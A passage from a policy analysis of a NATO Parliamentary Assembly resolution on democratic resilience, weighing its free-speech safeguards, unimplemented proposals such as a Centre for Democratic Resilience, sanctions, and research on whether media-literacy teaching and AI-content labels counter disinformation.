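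Only 23 of NATO's 32 members belong to the EU. Britain has taken a different approach. It makes foreign interference a criminal offence, and platforms must tackle content that amounts to it. This is closer to the Assembly's wording on hostile operations, but it leaves companies to judge whether a foreign power is behind a post, which took the Romanian state months. Allies could therefore pass quite different laws and all claim to have followed clause 15(g).

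### Does the resolution protect free speech?

Many people object to the whole approach because they think treating public debate as a security matter invites censorship. Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to the nation's survival, which makes secrecy and exceptional powers easier to justify. The risk is especially high with disinformation. Someone who opposes sending weapons to Ukraine may repeat a Russian argument without any contact with Russia, and an official can't tell from the post alone whether Russia was involved. Platforms also have a reason to delete doubtful posts, because a large fine for leaving up the wrong one could cost them far more than annoying a user.

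In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting, on security grounds. Critics objected that governments, not an independent regulator, had made the decision. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT France that July, partly because it was temporary and responded to a war. Either side can cite the case, because a security argument led to the ban but judges then had to decide whether the ban was proportionate.

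Allies also disagree about regulating platforms, and the sharpest divide is between the United States and the EU. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the constitutional right to free speech. In December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. It accused them of censoring Americans. Two months earlier, the Assembly had asked all Allies to regulate platforms, at a session that the American delegation could not attend. The Assembly might have dropped the word "regulate" if the American members had taken part in the debate, though they would probably have disagreed among themselves.

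The Assembly answers the objection in several parts of Resolution 498. In the preamble, it insists that any response must uphold openness, transparency and freedom of expression, and recognises that these areas remain mainly a national responsibility. It also lists free and pluralistic media among the things a resilient society needs. Clause 15(g) contains the safeguard about protecting speech "adequately".

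These principles are good but insufficient. National responsibility protects an Ally from NATO and other Allies, but it doesn't protect citizens from censorship by their own government. "Adequately" is weaker than the 2023 wording, when the Assembly asked Allies to *guarantee* respect for freedom of expression in their laws. A government could ban an opposition website and still quote either text, as long as it called the website part of a hostile operation.

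In the Assembly's defence, a two-page resolution can't contain a legal code, and one without legal force takes away nobody's rights. European Allies are also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, under which restrictions on speech must have a legal basis and be necessary in a democratic society, even when the aim is national security. But the resolution specifies which budget the money should come from, so it also had room for a sentence limiting regulation to covert behaviour, such as fake accounts and hidden payments, and leaving opinions alone. It could also have asked that anyone whose post or account is removed under these rules be told why and be able to appeal to someone independent of the government. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give reasons and hear complaints, so the Assembly had a model to copy.

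## Which recommendations have been carried out, and do such measures work?

Governments don't have to tell the Assembly what they have done about its resolutions, so checking whether a request had any effect mostly means comparing dates. A measure that predates the request cannot have resulted from it, and a later one may have had other causes. The proposed Centre for Democratic Resilience at NATO headquarters is the simplest case, because only NATO could open it and there is no sign that it has.

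### The Centre that NATO has not built

*Defending Democracies*, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's blueprint for the Centre, traces the idea to 2019. That year Gerald Connolly, then general rapporteur of the Political Committee, proposed it in a report called *NATO at 70* and the accompanying resolution. An independent expert group advising NATO's Secretary General supported the idea in 2020. Connolly became the Assembly's president that November, and from April 2021 he chaired a working group on the plan that heard from about a dozen experts and NATO officials. By the time of the blueprint, the Assembly had endorsed the Centre in 14 resolutions. It asked for the Centre again at least three times in 2025. Connolly died that May, five days before the plenary in Dayton adopted two of those requests.

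The Assembly says in the blueprint that it "was heard" in 2022, when NATO leaders put shared democratic values near the start of the Strategic Concept, the document that sets out the Alliance's purpose. Connolly had pressed for this at the Madrid summit. But Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier, which gave the leaders a strong reason of their own, and the claim of influence comes from the Assembly itself, which wanted the credit. The leaders adopted the language about values but did not create the office that was supposed to act on it.

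NATO decides by consensus, without voting, so any one of the 32 governments can stop a proposal, often without any public explanation. The Assembly names no objectors in its blueprint, but its assurances suggest what worried them. The Centre would be "flexible and voluntary", would help countries only on request, and would neither judge whether Allies respect democratic principles nor interfere in their internal affairs. These limits may make the Centre easier to accept, but they also make it less useful, because a government that is weakening its own courts or press is unlikely to ask for help.

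The Centre's purpose has also shifted. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's blueprint cites threats "from within and from without", including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In Resolution 498, the Centre's job is to share best practices and help Allies and partners counter foreign interference. Declaration 497, on Ukraine, presents it as a way to support Ukrainian reforms (NATO Parliamentary Assembly). Governments should find it easier to agree on a centre with a mainly outward focus, but they have still not done so.

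A less ambitious option would be to set up the Centre as a NATO-accredited "centre of excellence", like the one for strategic communications in Riga. The countries that choose to join such centres run and pay for them. The 2020 expert group had suggested this form. The Assembly has continued to call for a Centre at NATO headquarters, where it would have more standing but every Ally would have to agree to it.

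NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of 8 July 2026 does not mention the Centre or disinformation. It mentions hybrid threats once, in a list of problems that define the security environment, and AI only as something the Allies are adopting for their own armed forces. At the Washington summit in 2024, the leaders had promised to improve their ability to analyse and counter hostile disinformation. The omission is partly due to the declaration's length, since it has six clauses and the Washington declaration had nearly forty, as DCU's *Don’t Look Back in Ankara* (2026) points out.

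Officials continue to work on the problem at a lower level. Allies, partners, the EU and industry discussed Russia's hybrid activities at a symposium in Bucharest in October 2026, and resilience experts from 21 Allies and 15 partner countries met in Rome the following month (NATO, 2026). These meetings provide some of the exchange that the Centre was supposed to provide. The Assembly still lacks a permanent staff dedicated to this work and a contact whom parliaments could call shortly before an election.

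### Money, strategy and sanctions

It is almost impossible to check whether Allies have followed the request to spend part of the 1.5% of GDP on resilience to interference. In Ankara, the leaders announced that European Allies and Canada had raised their core defence investment by more than $139 billion in 2025, but they gave no figure for the wider 1.5% or for the share that went to fact-checkers or electoral commissions. Jamie Shea, a former NATO official, suggested to the Political Committee in Ljubljana that the Alliance draw up a five-year plan with benchmarks, covering Ukraine, hybrid warfare and collective defence (Deutscher Bundestag). Such a plan would at least give legislators a figure to ask about.

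In May 2025 the Assembly asked for a revised NATO strategy on hybrid threats, and in October it welcomed an updated one. But James Appathurai, a senior NATO official working on hybrid threats, had said publicly in December 2024 that the Alliance was already updating its 2015 strategy, so the Assembly's request did not start the revision. The Assembly had also wanted the strategy to impose consequences on attackers, but it did not say in its October resolution whether the updated strategy does so.

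Governments have done more about sanctions, though this work began before Resolution 498. In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions regime for Russia's destabilising activities abroad. That December, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation it accused of using generative AI to produce election disinformation for a network of fake news sites. The US action is close to what the Assembly later asked for, and it shows that investigators can sometimes link AI-made material to a particular organisation.

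In December 2025, after the resolution, the EU added twelve people and two organisations to its sanctions list. One was John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom the EU linked to fake news sites. Another was Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel whom it accused of spreading pro-Russian propaganda as a regular guest on television and radio. Running sites that pose as local newspapers is covert, whereas giving interviews under one's own name is much closer to expressing an opinion, even if the opinion is false and useful to Moscow. The Assembly's request for "meaningful" sanctions covers both cases and gives no criteria for distinguishing them.

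The EU's main laws on platforms and AI also predate the resolution, and enforcement has been slow. In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian election. A year later it imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, fining X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. Those failings make manipulation harder to detect, but the fine was not for a disinformation campaign.

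### The EU expands its work while the US closes offices

On 12 November 2025, a month after the Assembly had again asked for its Centre, the European Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience as part of its European Democracy Shield. The new body is supposed to connect national authorities and existing EU networks so they can spot and respond to foreign manipulation together. The Shield also includes a network of fact-checkers and guidance on the use of AI in elections.

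Despite the name, there is no evidence that the Assembly's work shaped the Democracy Shield, which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised in July 2024. Participation in the EU centre is voluntary, as it would be in the Assembly's, but the Commission could start with willing countries, so one reluctant government couldn't prevent the others from working together. For the nine NATO members outside the EU, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Turkey, the EU centre is no substitute for a body of which they are full members.

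National politicians have also adopted the EU's terms. In July 2026 the German Greens put a motion to the Bundestag for a "democracy shield" against disinformation, which they called a pillar of German and European security (Hausding (2026), in *Bekämpfung von Desinformationskampagnen*). The motion's title suggests that the idea came from the EU, although Germany's delegates to the Assembly were also a plausible source.

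The United States has instead cut back its work against foreign influence operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew its mandate. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, accusing it of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki.

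These closures matter to every Ally because much attribution depends on American intelligence and on access to American companies. The FBI had helped expose Meliorator, the Russian program for creating fictitious citizens, only seven months before its task force closed. The closures also make the Assembly's Centre less likely. An American congressman came up with the idea, but the US government would now have to approve a NATO office for work that it has been closing down at home. It may not have been the obstacle in 2021, when it still ran such offices itself, but it probably would be one now.

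### What the Assembly did in 2026

*The Assembly's Priorities for 2026* lists four priorities, including protecting "strategic assets, including democratic systems, from hybrid threats and coercion". Democracy is still on the agenda, but it is now grouped with cables and ports.

The change is clearer in the programme of the Committee on Democracy and Security. In 2025, the committee devoted two reports to Chinese disinformation and election cybersecurity. For 2026, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly announced three reports from the committee, on comprehensive security, counter-terrorism and undersea infrastructure. Dimitrios Kairidis and Viviane Teitelbaum, who wrote the two 2025 reports, took on the comprehensive security and undersea infrastructure reports. None of the three abstracts mentions AI, and disinformation appears only once, as one of several problems that overlap with terrorist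 threats.

Kairidis's general report follows naturally from his earlier work. "Comprehensive security" means preparing the whole of society, not only the armed forces, for anything from persistent hybrid attacks to a major war. He planned to look for gaps in civil defence and recommend how authorities, companies, infrastructure operators and citizens could work together. A country prepared in this way might cope better with a disinformation campaign during a blackout, when people can't easily check what they hear. But the abstract has nothing on elections or platforms, the subjects of the Assembly's most specific requests in 2025.

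The sessions had a similar emphasis. In a press release before the Vilnius session of 29 May to 1 June, Lithuania's parliament listed resilience to hybrid threats among the main themes, alongside collective defence, Ukraine and military innovation (BNS's *Spring Session of the NATO PA will take place in Vilnius* (2026)). In June, the Assembly's list of its recent texts on democratic resilience still had nothing newer than 2025 (NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Democratic resilience*). The Berlin session in November opened with attention to hybrid attacks but focused mainly on the war in Ukraine and Europe's defence (Euronews' *Berlin* (2026)). Mark Rutte told delegates there that "stronger societal resilience" was one of NATO's four priorities, after defence investment, industrial production and support for Ukraine (The Brussels Times' *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly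 speech* (2026)).

AI-enabled disinformation therefore seems to have lost prominence in 2026, a year after gaining it. The committee gave the subject no report of its own in a year when AI systems were improving quickly. However, abstracts only show what a committee plans to study, and a finished report on comprehensive security may well discuss disinformation at length.

PACE, the assembly of the 46-member Council of Europe, went further into the subject with a report on AI and democracy in June 2026. The Council deals with human rights and can draft treaties on its concerns. In 2024 it opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which requires states that join to take measures to stop AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions and processes. However, the convention does not cover national defence and leaves states wide freedom over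 national security. NATO's legislators work mainly on these matters, so one might have expected them to take more interest in the gap.

### Whether media-literacy teaching works

Huang, Jia and Yu (2024), in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, combined 49 experiments on media-literacy teaching, with 81,155 participants in total. Training improved the ability to tell true from false by 0.76 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another), which is large for this kind of research. It lowered belief in false claims by only 0.27. The studies varied widely, and many tested people soon after a short lesson, so the averages probably overstate what a national programme would achieve.

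In *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News in the United States and India*, Guess, Lerner, Lyons and colleagues (2020) tested a cheaper approach by showing people a short list of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips widened the gap between Americans' accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5%. Among highly educated Indians online, the gap widened by 17.5%, but a version delivered in person in rural India had no clear effect. The effect in the United States had shrunk some weeks later.

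The effects of longer teaching seem to last longer. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Sichart report a trial with more than 13,500 teenagers in 583 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Some were randomly assigned to a course of classroom lessons about misinformation, mostly on health. These pupils became better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement lasted at least four months. Their parents, who had not attended, also improved. This trial is the best support for the Assembly's request for literacy teaching through formal education. But Bihar is very unlike most NATO countries, and a rumour about a miracle cure is easier to test against evidence than a story about a minister's secret deal.

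The Assembly does not discuss the risk that measures against disinformation also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, in which media-literacy material and fact-checks made people more doubtful of both false and true claims. The Assembly says Russia aims partly to make people trust nothing, so a badly designed lesson could further that aim. Programmes should be judged on whether pupils accept reliable reports as well as whether they reject false ones.

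AI also makes traditional lessons in spotting fakes less useful. Pupils can learn to look for strange hands or unnatural speech, but Diel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes and found an average accuracy of about 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Training and other help raised it to about 65%. The fakes in those studies are several years old, and newer ones have fewer visible faults. A pupil who hears the recording of a candidate promising a ministry to a donor would do better to ask who published it first and whether anyone reliable has confirmed it.

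### Whether labels on AI content work

Labelling depends less on the public's skills. It is the main way the EU has tried to provide the transparency about AI that the Assembly wants, although Resolution 498 does not call for labelling by name.

Labelling content as AI-generated changes what people believe, though not always in the right direction. The label describes how the content was made, but voters care about whether it's true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*. Readers rated labelled headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein,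 Péloquin-Skulski and colleagues found much the same with social media posts. Telling people that AI had made a post lowered their belief in it even when it was not misleading.

Labels may not make AI-written messages any less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points on average. Participants who were told that an AI had written the message mostly believed it, but they were persuaded as much as the other participants, which is reasonable if the argument is good.

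Video is even harder to undo. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it. Some people who believed the warning still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt. The samples were small, and participants were not deciding how to vote. Even so, a candidate targeted by a fake recording could not count on a label to repair the damage.

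All of these experiments depend on the label being there. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms and found that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Stricter enforcement of the EU's rules could raise that figure for content from mainstream generators, but partial labelling may even help a hostile operation that avoids those generators. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers were more likely to believe the false headlines without one. If voters come to expect a label on anything made with AI, they may assume that a forged recording without one is real.
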